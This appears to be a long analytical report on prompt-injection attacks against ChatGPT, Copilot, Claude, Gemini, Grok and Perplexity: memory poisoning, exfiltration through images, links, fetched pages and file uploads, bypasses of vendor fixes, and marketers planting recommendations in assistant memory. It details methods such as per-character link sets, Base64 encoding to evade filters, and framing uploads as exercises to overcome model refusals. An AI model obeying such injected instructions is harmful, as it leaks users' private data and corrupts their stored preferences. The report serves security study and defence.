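Consumer assistants may also make a planted memory easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues repeated the foreground test with a user who asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the share of attacks in which the memory was saved, hidden and effective fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved 67.9% of the memories, so the user would have had to read the report and delete them. A "Memory updated" notice gives a user the same chance to find and delete a planted memory, and an email cannot make the model omit the notice if the product's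 own software displays it.

Any percentage measured on a live product could also go out of date quickly. After Rehberger's original text stopped working on ChatGPT, a test that reused it would have recorded a storage rate of zero, even though another wording still worked.

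## How private data leaves the assistant

A language model produces text, which stays between the user and the vendor until the user or another program sends it elsewhere. Most of the thefts described here use a web address to send it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a request for a page or picture delivers the whole address to the server, and that servers commonly log the addresses they receive. Suppose an injected instruction makes the model write the user's city into an address such as `attacker.example/collect?data=Leeds`. Once any program requests that address, the attacker can read "Leeds" in the server's log, even if no such page exists.

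The main channels differ in who sends the data, which affects who could notice or block it:

| Channel | What sends the data | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| An image in the reply | The user's app or browser, automatically | A tiny or invisible picture |
| A link in the reply | The user's browser, after a click | An unfamiliar address |
| A page the assistant fetches | The vendor's servers | Often nothing |
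| A write to a shared service | A tool the assistant controls | A tool call, or a new file or event |

### Images that load by themselves

Chatbots format their replies with Markdown, simple codes that the app turns into headings, links and pictures. If the model writes the code for a picture, the app requests that picture as soon as it displays the reply. In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko demonstrated that this request can leak data from ChatGPT, using a one-pixel image (Willison, 2023).

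Microsoft fixed the same leak in Bing Chat that May with a Content Security Policy, a header that limits which domains a page may load images from. OpenAI took until December to add a different fix, `url_safe`, the address check that was missing from the Mac app in the SpAIware attack. Willison (2023) called this fix "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked outside images altogether.

### What url_safe checks

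ChatGPT leaves out any link or image that OpenAI's server judges unsafe. According to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, an early version of this check mostly looked for the address in text the user had supplied. If an address existed before the model handled the private data, the model could not have written the data into it. But the model can still reveal data by choosing among existing addresses. Imperva supplied one fixed address for each letter and digit, then had ChatGPT display images from them in the order that spelled out a secret. The log of the server hosting the images showed which addresses ChatGPT had chosen.

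If the attacker supplies N different addresses, each request can carry up to this much information:

`bits per request = log₂ N`

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request reveals one character, or about 5.2 bits. With 4,096 addresses, each request carries 12 bits, enough to identify one word from a list of that length. Sending a six-digit login code takes only ten addresses and six requests. Copying a mailbox this way would be impractical, but a password, a name or a diagnosis is short enough to send.

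Imperva found that the check also accepted any URL with no path after the domain, so an attacker could buy one domain per character for a dollar or two each. It accepted any path on openai.com as well.

OpenAI later made the check more complicated. Tenable inferred from its tests that `url_safe` considered whether the domain was trusted, whether the address had a subdomain or parameters, and what the conversation contained. The bing.com domain always passed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (TRA-2025-06) explains that Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed sites. The check approved bing.com without accounting for the redirect, so anyone whose site was in Bing's index had a trusted address that led to their own server.

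An attacker cannot add data to these Bing addresses, so Tenable got Bing to index a page for every letter. ChatGPT leaked "Hello" by displaying the images for H, E, L, L and O. Such a message can be harder to read because the browser may load the images out of order and may take the second L from its cache without a new request.

Tenable reported the bypass on 10 December 2024 and published it in 2025 without a fix from OpenAI. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates a stronger version of `url_safe` to around August 2025. Rehberger says this version stopped the bypasses he had presented, but he does not mention Tenable's.

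### SearchLeak and the race to load an image

Microsoft also trusted Bing, with worse results. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, the workplace version, that got past two defences against image leaks:

1. The victim clicks a link with a prompt that makes Copilot find an email and put its subject line in an image's address.
2. Copilot's answer appears on screen while the model is still writing it. The browser requests the image as soon as its code arrives.
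3. When the answer is complete, Microsoft's software turns any such code into plain text so that it cannot load anything. By then, the request has already gone.

The page's Content Security Policy should still have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to bing.com. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, and Microsoft's servers then fetch the picture. The browser contacted only Bing, and Bing requested the attacker's address, which contained the subject line.

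Each of Tenable's Bing links could reveal only one letter. SearchLeak could send a whole subject line at once, which sometimes contains a login code, because Bing's image search would fetch any address. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical and fixed it. Taler recommends cleaning the answer as the browser displays it, because waiting until the answer is finished is too late.

### Links that wait for a click

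The model can also put private data in an ordinary link. The data leaves only if the user clicks the link, which makes this channel less reliable.

Other software can remove the need for a click. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may load a link to show a preview of the page. The security company PromptArmor found that this could leak data from AI agents used through these apps, and that OpenClaw was exposed by default on Telegram. Email programs can cause a similar leak. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in which the agent emailed the user without asking for approval. When the user opened the message, an image in it sent data out. A vendor can therefore secure its own chat window and still leak data through another program that displays the model's text.

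### ShadowLeak

An assistant that fetches web pages can send the data itself. The ShadowLeak attack used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user had connected Gmail and asked for research on that day's emails. One email contained an employee's name and address. Another, from the attacker, told ChatGPT to look up that employee on a supposed compliance website, putting the personal details in the web address. ChatGPT opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor an employer's network filter could detect the request.

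`url_safe`, which OpenAI had used since 2023 to check addresses in ChatGPT's replies, did not prevent this. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

The model was harder to manipulate. It refused direct requests to send the data, and sometimes searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers got further by naming the browsing tool and telling the model to retry after failures, but in some runs the model still left out the personal details. They finally told it to convert the details to Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and presented this as a security measure. Anyone can reverse Base64, so it doesn't keep the details secret, but it made the address look harmless to later checks.

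Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces text from the same email and says that it worked 50% of the time, which is still high for an attack that takes only one email. Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI an improved one a day after its first report, so the two figures may describe different versions.

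### The fix and ZombieAgent

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report. After the fix, ChatGPT opened links only exactly as it had received them. This blocked the original attack, in which the model added the stolen details to a link's address.

On 26 September Radware reported a way around the fix. In *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains a ready-made link for every letter and digit, plus one for spaces. ChatGPT finds the private data and opens the links that spell it out. This complies with OpenAI's rule because ChatGPT never changes an address. Imperva had used the same method on images when `url_safe` was new.

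ZombieAgent also handled characters that arrive out of order by using a separate link for each character in each position, such as one for "a" in first place and another for "a" in second place. A block of *b* characters then needs 36*b* links, not counting spaces, so a ten-character password needs 360. The attacker can generate the links automatically.

OpenAI had two further rules to stop such a theft from repeating through memory. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after it had used a connector, and it could not open an attacker's link that was stored in memory. Radware split the attack so that neither rule applied:

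1. The victim gives ChatGPT a file with hidden instructions, which save two notes to memory. One tells ChatGPT to read an email with a particular subject before every reply and do what it says. The other tells it to save any sensitive information the user mentions.
2. In a later chat, ChatGPT loads the memory first and then opens Gmail through the connector. OpenAI had blocked only the opposite order.
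3. The email supplies the links, so ChatGPT does not have to open any link from memory.
4. ChatGPT leaks the data and then answers the user's question.

This arrangement also leaves the attacker's instructions in the inbox, so the attacker could presumably replace them by sending another email with the same subject, without changing the memory note.

In another version, ChatGPT leaks email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server automatically sends the same hostile email to each address. The attack spreads further only if a recipient has connected their email account to ChatGPT and asks it to do something there.

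OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless they met conditions such as appearing in a well-known public index. The August rule depended only on whether the model had changed the address, while the new rule depends on whether the address existed independently of the attack.

### Copilot's check on the first request

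Microsoft's consumer Copilot had checks on the data being sent as well as on the address. It usually required a reason to fetch a page, and it could remove sensitive information from the address before making the request. Varonis found in its Reprompt research that the removal applied only to the first request. When the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results, it removed a test phrase from the first address but sent it in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

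Copilot then continued to exchange data with the attacker's server through later requests. Each page the server returned contained instructions to send something else, such as the user's location or a summary of their last chat. The attacker could read each answer before choosing the next question.

In CoSnitch, data left through the same page-fetching feature. An injected prompt had Copilot collect information from a connected account, put it in an address, and "summarise" the page at that address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis points out that encoding the data in Base64 helps it pass filters that look for passwords or access keys. The resulting request looks like Copilot's other page requests, so a company monitoring network traffic would have trouble spotting it. Varonis says it has seen no sign that criminals used CoSnitch.

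A filter of this kind has to recognise private data in every form the model can write it. The model can translate, encode or split a password, but the filter may be able to detect only the original form.

### Anthropic's own file service

Claudy Day used a service that Anthropic had approved. Claude can run code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that can contact only a few hosts, so Luz could not make this code contact his own server. Claude also refused to fetch suspicious addresses, and its fetching tool was unavailable during the first message, when the injected prompt ran.

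The list of allowed hosts included Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude. Luz first planned to send the stolen data there as a prompt under an attacker's account, but Anthropic does not let account holders read back the prompts sent with their keys. Uploading the data to the API's file storage did work. Claude uploaded a file with the attacker's access key, and the attacker could later open it by asking Claude about it from their own account. Each file could be as large as 500 MB, far more than a web address can hold.

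To get Claude to cooperate, the prompt presented the upload as a programming exercise and the access key as a dummy. Anthropic was still working to fix this upload route and the open redirect when Luz published the attack.

Rehberger had already shown this method in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Willison reported that PromptArmor used it in January 2026 to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. A list of allowed domains cannot prevent this theft, because the user's account and the attacker's are on the same domain. The sandbox would also have to check whose key the request contains.

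Miggo's attack on Gemini, which copied private meetings into a new event, used a calendar in a similar way.

### What the fixes cost and what gets past them

Each of the main fixes takes away something users want:

| Fix | What the user loses | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed domains | Images and pages from the rest of the web | Redirects, services that forward requests, and accounts on an allowed domain |
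| Block addresses built by the model | Pages the assistant can reach only by filling in an address, such as a timetable for a given date | A choice between ready-made links |
| Fetch only addresses already known to be public | Automatic access to new, private or personalised pages | A choice between public pages |
| Ask the user to confirm | Time and attention | A user who approves without checking |

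Lists of allowed domains also need maintenance. Willison reports that Salesforce's workplace agent allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received the leaked data.

According to Willison in *Claude API*, Anthropic applied the rule against model-built addresses to Claude's web fetching from the start. In the chat app, Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited the links on fetched pages in July 2026. His website told Claude to find the user's profile by following alphabetical links. Each page had links that added one more letter, so Claude could spell out the user's name without writing an address itself. Paul obtained the user's name, city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped Claude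 from following links on fetched pages. As a result, Claude can no longer read an article and open one of its references unless the user or a search supplies the address.

OpenAI now checks links against the records of an independent crawler, a program that records public web pages without access to any user's chats or account. If the crawler has already recorded the exact address, ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites because trusted sites can redirect to other sites and because people learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. In March 2026, OpenAI said that the check also covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, where ShadowLeak had worked.

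An address with someone's password in it is unlikely to be in the crawler's index, but an attacker can publish one page per character and wait for the crawler to find them. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this method in its technical paper, and that a large blog probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed, one for each letter and digit. Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from visiting the same address twice in a session. That would stop the simplest version, which revisits a page whenever a character repeats. An attacker could get around this restriction with ZombieAgent's numbered links, which never repeat, but would need 360 indexed pages to steal ten characters.

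As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address the user types as safe for the rest of the chat, which may leave another gap. A prompt filled in by a deep link also counts as the user's message once the user presses send, so an attacker could use one to get a full set of addresses approved. Rehberger does not report testing this, and OpenAI may treat such prompts differently.

Confirmation helps only if people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers of its programming tool, Claude Code, by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, according to Willison. Anthropic used the result to argue for automatic approval, and people who approve commands all day may be less careful than someone who sees a rare warning in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its warning can show users the information about to be sent,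 which gives them more to judge by than a bare request for permission. But an attack that uses one indexed page per character would not trigger the warning.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a setting, Lockdown Mode, that blocks many of these routes at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for enterprise plans in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of pages that OpenAI already holds. An injected instruction can still make ChatGPT choose between 36 cached pages, but the attacker's server receives no requests, so the attacker learns nothing from the choice.

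Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, which lets ChatGPT carry out tasks on websites. It also stops ChatGPT downloading files for analysis and limits images in replies. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with the protections, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Search results may be missing or out of date. These are large losses for someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to search the web or manage email, and OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

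Willison approves of Lockdown Mode's design because it is enforced by fixed rules, not by a model that an attacker could manipulate. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode stops every leak, and lists enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks. The setting does not cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

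Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, so a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still save a false preference. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, for example to run Deep Research. A memory saved while the mode was on could then load in a chat where the routes it blocks for sending data out are open, and only ChatGPT's ordinary protections would be in place to stop a leak.

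## Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memory

A preference planted in an assistant's memory can earn money for the company it favours even if no data leaves the user's account. Ordinary businesses have begun planting such preferences to promote themselves, a practice that Microsoft named *AI recommendation poisoning* in February 2026. This is the clearest evidence that people outside security research are trying to write to the memory of other people's assistants.

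### What Microsoft found in email

For 60 days, Microsoft's Defender security team reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. It found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the opening of its post) meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. The targets included Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*.

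A typical prompt was attached to a "Summarize with AI" button and contained two requests, one to summarise the page and another to remember the site as a trusted source on its subject. The user got a real summary, so nothing seemed wrong. The model received both requests as one message from the user, and the memory feature is meant to save preferences when the user asks.

The most aggressive prompts contained whole paragraphs of advertising copy, including product features, for the assistant to remember. One promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known website, and another came from a security vendor. Microsoft says every case involved a real company and none involved hackers or scammers.

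Microsoft also warns of a side effect. Many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that treats the whole site as authoritative might give more weight to a hostile comment there. Tenable's attack through a blog comment makes this plausible, but Microsoft does not report testing it.

### CiteMET and similar tools

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, in particular a code package called CiteMET and a web form it calls the AI Share URL Creator. The form's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, advertises the form as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory".

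Both tools grew out of *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025), a blog post from 29 June 2025. Yesilyurt, a marketer whose traffic from Google was falling, proposed placing buttons for AI assistants wherever a site would put social media sharing buttons. His sample links contained requests to summarise one of his articles, then to remember, trust or cite his site in future. He called this "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, which means getting a site to rank well in search results. He suggested that shops run such a campaign before Black Friday, so that assistants would already remember the brand when customers asked what to buy.

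Yesilyurt's evidence is mainly screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. These visits don't show that memory had any effect. A reader who clicks the button gets a summary that may link to the article, and following that link counts as a visit from an assistant even if the assistant saved nothing to memory. Days later, in *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), Yesilyurt wrote that hundreds of people had responded, that teams had started testing the method, and that he had done no paid consulting on it.

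In *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, the package's maintainer, Berry (2025), compares the method to building an email list and says its effect compounds over time. He also suggests that shared chats could become training data and make a brand more visible in future models. He offers no measurements for either claim.

Berry tells site owners to avoid "manipulative prompts" such as orders to ignore previous instructions, because assistants detect and ignore them. The prompt he recommends politely asks for a summary and then asks the assistant to remember the brand as an expert. Like the courteous emails in the GhostWriter experiments, this prompt would be hard for a filter to distinguish from a genuine request.

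Berry also points out that the prompt stays in the user's conversation history. An assistant that searches past chats could therefore retrieve the request to trust a company even if it never saved a separate note.

### What the count leaves open

Microsoft counted attempts. It does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a memory, or whether any answer changed.

It did demonstrate storage once, with a fictitious site called ProductivityHub. The Decoder describes the screenshots, which include a memory dated 29 January 2026 and a button that leads to Perplexity. The memory records ProductivityHub as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The demonstration did not include a later question to test whether the assistant favoured the site.

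Some coverage overstates the evidence. Microsoft's post opens with an imaginary finance chief who commits millions to a cloud company that her assistant recommends. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* retells the story without saying it is invented. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that the technique "worked against" Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and others, which Microsoft never claimed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) mentions over 50 companies, but that figure is apparently the number of prompts.

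The sample also comes from email traffic, although the practice mostly happens on websites. It includes newsletters and links that people send each other but misses any button whose link nobody emailed, so the 31 companies are a minimum. Microsoft doesn't say how many AI links it reviewed in total, so nobody can calculate what share of them contained a memory instruction.

Microsoft's search method may also have shaped its results. It reports that all the prompts contained wording meant to make them last, such as "remember", and the search queries it published for security teams look for such words. If the researchers used similar queries, they would have found this pattern even if promotional prompts without such wording were in circulation. The published queries also check only certain domains, which do not include X or Google Search. Berry's instructions cover Google's AI Mode and the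 version of Grok on X, so a company could follow them without these queries detecting its prompts.

Microsoft adds that in "multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviours. This probably refers to Copilot, since the preceding sentence is about Copilot's protections, but Microsoft does not identify the behaviours or explain what changed. The cause may be that Copilot had stopped running linked prompts automatically for some users by November 2025. That change would stop a one-click demonstration from working without making Copilot any less likely to save the memory once the user pressed send.

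Outsiders could still write to Copilot's memory after the statement. Microsoft did not patch CoSnitch, which included a memory write, until August.

### Later evidence on use and effect

Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, published after Microsoft's study, describes buttons on live commercial sites. One company, which sells software for managing users' consent to data collection, used buttons to instruct assistants to summarise a blog post and treat its site as a source of expertise in future. Another, which sells web security software, put "ask AI" buttons on pages comparing it with its competitors. The prompt behind one instructed Grok to base its summary only on the company's own page and save the company's domain as a trusted source.

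These cases show that companies kept using the technique, but Reflectiz gives no count, and it sells a service that detects such links. It also claims that the prompts run immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but Claude's website waits for the user to press send.

In a much larger survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl and confirmed injected prompts on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. With two further sources, they found about 1,500 prompts meant to manipulate reputations. One template, found on 540 pages of a single host, instructed models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to distrust all others.

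Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so their result is not a count of summary buttons and would have missed most of the polite requests that Berry recommends. Looser searches can return an overwhelming number of false matches, as Google found when it scanned Common Crawl for injected prompts. Many of those false matches were in research papers.

Tests of effectiveness have also focused on text in pages. In 5,200 trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested consumer products in June 2026, using an instruction openly labeled as one. One assistant obeyed it and three warned the user. These results probably understate how effective a button can be, because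 the model receives the button's prompt as the user's own message.

A planted promotion can also make an assistant less likely to recommend a brand. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes more than 4,500 trials in which seven models recommended wireless earbuds from 40 documents, one of which contained an injected promotion. The promotion raised the brand's recommendation rate by 23 percentage points on GPT models but lowered it by 18 points on Claude Sonnet and 46 points on Claude Opus. If crude promotions make models recommend a brand less, a company could plant them for a competitor's brand to harm it. The result may not apply to memory, though, because a saved note can look like the user's own preference.

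No published test has measured whether clicking one of these buttons changes an assistant's later recommendations. A researcher could easily run one by clicking the buttons in some new accounts and not in others, then asking the assistant the same shopping questions in every account a week later. In laboratory tests, saved rules often changed how assistants did later tasks, but a note that a website is trustworthy is vaguer than a rule about how to do a task, so its effect could be small. The effect could also shrink as the method spreads, because a user who clicks such buttons on several rival sites ends up with several trusted sources.

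### Attack or aggressive marketing

Microsoft classifies the practice as an attack, under memory poisoning in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It also compares the buttons to adware, which displays advertising the user never agreed to, and to SEO poisoning, the manipulation of search results.

The marketers reply that the reader chooses to click and gets something useful. Berry argues that a summary button offers more than a social media button, which only shares a link. Yesilyurt says that every indexed website already feeds these models, and that his method only lets publishers guide how that happens. He told The Stack that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*).

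The definition of prompt injection does not separate harmful summary buttons from harmless ones, because an outsider writes the prompt behind every button and the model follows it. It matters more whether the user agreed to the request and whether the company concealed it. The plug-in described in sureplugins' *SureShare AI* is a useful comparison because its ready-made prompt contains only a request to summarize and cite the article. The other examples in the table come from Reflectiz.

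| What the prompt asks for | What the user agreed to | What the company concealed |
|---|---|---|
| A summary that cites the article (SureShare AI) | A summary, and the citation affects only that answer | Little |
| An answer to a flattering question about a payment company | One answer about the company | Little, because the wording reveals the bias |
| A summary, and future trust in the consent-software company | The summary only | The button mentions only a summary |
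| A comparison based on the security company's own page, and future trust in its site | The comparison only | The button suggests an independent opinion |

The critics have the better case on consent. Someone who clicks "Summarize" has agreed to a summary, not to a saved memory that affects later chats. Yesilyurt's good intentions do not change this, because users cannot refuse a request they do not know about. The saved memory may also be false. In Microsoft's demonstration, the assistant recorded a company's opinion of itself as the user's preference.

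Microsoft calls the instructions "hidden", which is only partly right. Its own screenshots show the full prompt in the message box, and hovering over the button reveals it in the link. An attentive user could read it before pressing send, which is impossible with white text on a white page. The button's label is deceptive, however, and Search Engine Journal objected to it because users are not told that the link will write to their ChatGPT memory.

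A company could answer most of this criticism by changing the label to "Summarise this page and remember us as a trusted source", but neither Yesilyurt nor Berry recommends this. If honest labels would drive most users away, the method depends on people not noticing the memory instruction. In that case, the instruction is an unauthorised change to their stored data, even though a biased recommendation usually does less harm than a stolen password. A button that requests only a summary and a citation is ordinary marketing.

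Google may begin treating such manipulation as spam. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has clarified that its Search spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. A company that depends on Google for visitors might take the threat of a search penalty seriously, but it is unclear whether the policies apply to a button that writes to another company's assistant. Even if they do, a penalty would not delete memories already saved.

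### Why blocking data theft does not help

A company that plants a recommendation only needs the assistant to show its user a biased answer in the chat. The user may then visit the company's site or buy its product. OpenAI's link checks would not stop this, because no address contains private data. Even an assistant without internet access could recommend the company from memory.

For the same reason, the company does not learn directly whether its note was saved. Yesilyurt and Berry both have to look for signs of success in visits from AI assistants. That uncertainty would be a serious problem for a thief after one particular password, but it matters little to a marketer. The button is free, it tries to save a note for every visitor who clicks, and most of the notes can fail without anyone noticing.

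One of the protections Microsoft lists for Copilot separates the user's instructions from outside content, but a prompt carried in a link arrives as part of the user's instructions. Microsoft also advises users to look through the assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise.

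## Why products from different companies share the same weaknesses

Companies that plant recommendations use nearly the same links and wording for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, which come from five different companies. Security researchers have also carried attacks from one product to another. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, December 2024) describes exploits that Rehberger had already published against products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

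These shared weaknesses have three plausible explanations. The models may be unable to tell instructions from data reliably (the *model explanation*). The vendors may offer such similar features that an attack on one product suggests an attack on the next, even though the products share no code (the *feature explanation*). Or the assistants may act with the user's full authority no matter who wrote the instruction (the *authority explanation*). All three could be true, but they predict different patterns in which attacks succeed and which fail.

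### What researchers have demonstrated on each product

In the table, "fixed" means the vendor closed the published attack, although another may still work. "Not found" means the product appears to lack the feature. "Unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because nobody has tested the product.

| | Prompt links | Outside text | Lasting memory | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
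| ChatGPT | Demonstrated, then fixed (July 2025) | Demonstrated (November 2025) | Demonstrated (November 2025) | Demonstrated, then fixed (December 2025) |
| Copilot Personal | Demonstrated, then fixed (August 2026) | Demonstrated, then fixed (August 2026) | Demonstrated, then fixed (August 2026) | Demonstrated, then fixed (August 2026) |
| Gemini | Not found (February 2026) | Invisible text: demonstrated (September 2025). Calendar text: demonstrated, then fixed (January 2026) | Demonstrated (February 2025) | Demonstrated, then fixed (January 2026) |
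| Claude | Demonstrated, then fixed (by July 2026) | Demonstrated (July 2026) | Unknown | File upload: demonstrated (March 2026). Page links: demonstrated, then fixed (2026) |
| Perplexity | Comet browser: demonstrated (August 2025). Website: unknown | Comet browser: demonstrated (August 2025) | Unknown | Comet browser: demonstrated (August 2025) |
| Grok | Unknown | Demonstrated (August 2026) | Unknown | Demonstrated (August 2026) |

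Researchers have demonstrated an attack in 19 of the 24 cells. The gaps partly reflect which products they have tested. At least five teams have attacked ChatGPT, whereas Perplexity's entries all concern one browser, Comet. LayerX attacked Comet through links, and Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed in August 2025 that Comet would follow instructions hidden in a Reddit comment when a user asked it to summarise the page. Perplexity marked both of LayerX's reports "not applicable", according to CyberInsider's *Comet AI browser vulnerable to full data exfiltration via malicious URLs*. It is unclear whether Perplexity later fixed those flaws.

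Three of the unknown cells concern memory in Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Microsoft found companies trying to write to the memory of all three. It reports that such attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, but does not rank the assistants. The unknown cells are therefore a poor reason to think that any of the three is safer than ChatGPT.

Two entries have changed little since the attacks first appeared. In its July 2026 report, Oasis Security still described Claude's file upload as a working way to send data out, four months after first publishing the method. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a full demonstration in December 2024 in which Grok leaked data after reading other users' posts, images and PDFs. In August 2026, Adversa AI got Grok to send out private data after it opened a hostile web page, including the user's name, location, subscription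 tier and conversation history. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) lists the flaw as unpatched on 20 August, in a summary marked as AI-generated.

### Gemini's missing prompt link

Gemini is the only product in the table that seems to lack one of the four features, prompt links. The browser extension *Prompt Runner for Google Gemini* adds these links, which Gemini does not support by default, according to the extension's Chrome Web Store page. In *Extension*, a post on the forum of the Mac tool PopClip, a developer explains having to simulate keystrokes because Gemini lacks such links. Google provides a shortcut, but the user has to type "@gemini" and the prompt into Chrome's address bar.

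A hostile website could still get text into Gemini by another route. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes an attack through Google Search, which does accept a query in a link:

1. The victim visits the website. A script starts a Google search for the attacker's instruction, waits just long enough for Google to record it, and stops the browser from leaving the page.
2. The script repeats this with other searches. Gemini would not process very long queries, so Tenable split the instruction into parts. Flooding the history also made the attack more reliable for people who search a lot.
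3. Later, the victim talks to Gemini's search personalisation model, which reads the search history to tailor its answers.
4. Gemini follows the planted instruction and puts the user's saved information into a link. The data leaves if the user clicks.

This attack also uses cross-site request forgery, targeting Google Search to attack Gemini indirectly. Google withdrew the vulnerable model. Gemini had no prompt links, which protected it from one kind of attack, but it still read another source that outsiders could write to.

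### How far the models explain the pattern

If models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, instructions planted in outside text should work against every company's assistant. Such attacks have worked against products from all six companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI train their own models, so a mistake in one company's code cannot explain this.

However, the column is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers publish attacks that work and seldom report products that resisted them. Tests that use the same method on several products are more informative. FireTail's invisible characters reached Gemini and Grok, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove them, probably because ordinary software cleaned the text before the model ran. When Search Engine World tried an openly labelled instruction on twelve assistants, only one followed it. The models are vulnerable,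 but how often an attack succeeds depends on its wording and on the software around the model.

Prompt links don't fit the model explanation at all, because their text arrives as the user's own message.

### How far similar features explain it

Attacks through prompt links fit the explanation that products share weaknesses because they share features. Five products accept a prompt in a URL parameter named `q`, and researchers have attacked four of them through a link, counting Perplexity's browser. Varonis cited Tenable's earlier work on ChatGPT and LayerX's on Perplexity when it introduced its attack on Copilot. Its researchers could get the idea from a similar feature in another product, without seeing Microsoft's code.

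The assistants' shared use of `q` for the query helps attackers whether or not the vendors copied each other. Copying is hard to show because OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic could all have followed search engines. Google Search also uses `q`, and browser shortcuts work with any site that accepts a query this way.

Data leaks have spread across companies in a similar way. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* adds xAI to a "growing list" of laboratories whose features let injected prompts leak data. A weakness specific to Grok was that its system prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location, so an attacker had personal data to steal even in a new chat.

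The damage from an attack depends on what the assistant is allowed to do once it has accepted the instruction, not on the shared feature itself. A prompt link to a chatbot with no memory, web access or connected accounts could produce a bad answer and little else.

### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy, which David C applies to language models, comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

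Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

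The compiler needed the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own permission to write the statistics in the directory, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied. An assistant makes the same mistake when it follows a web page's instruction to save a memory, because it uses its access to the user's account on behalf of someone who has none. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recounts applying Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to ChatGPT and Gemini when he found that a hostile email could make an assistant call a tool.

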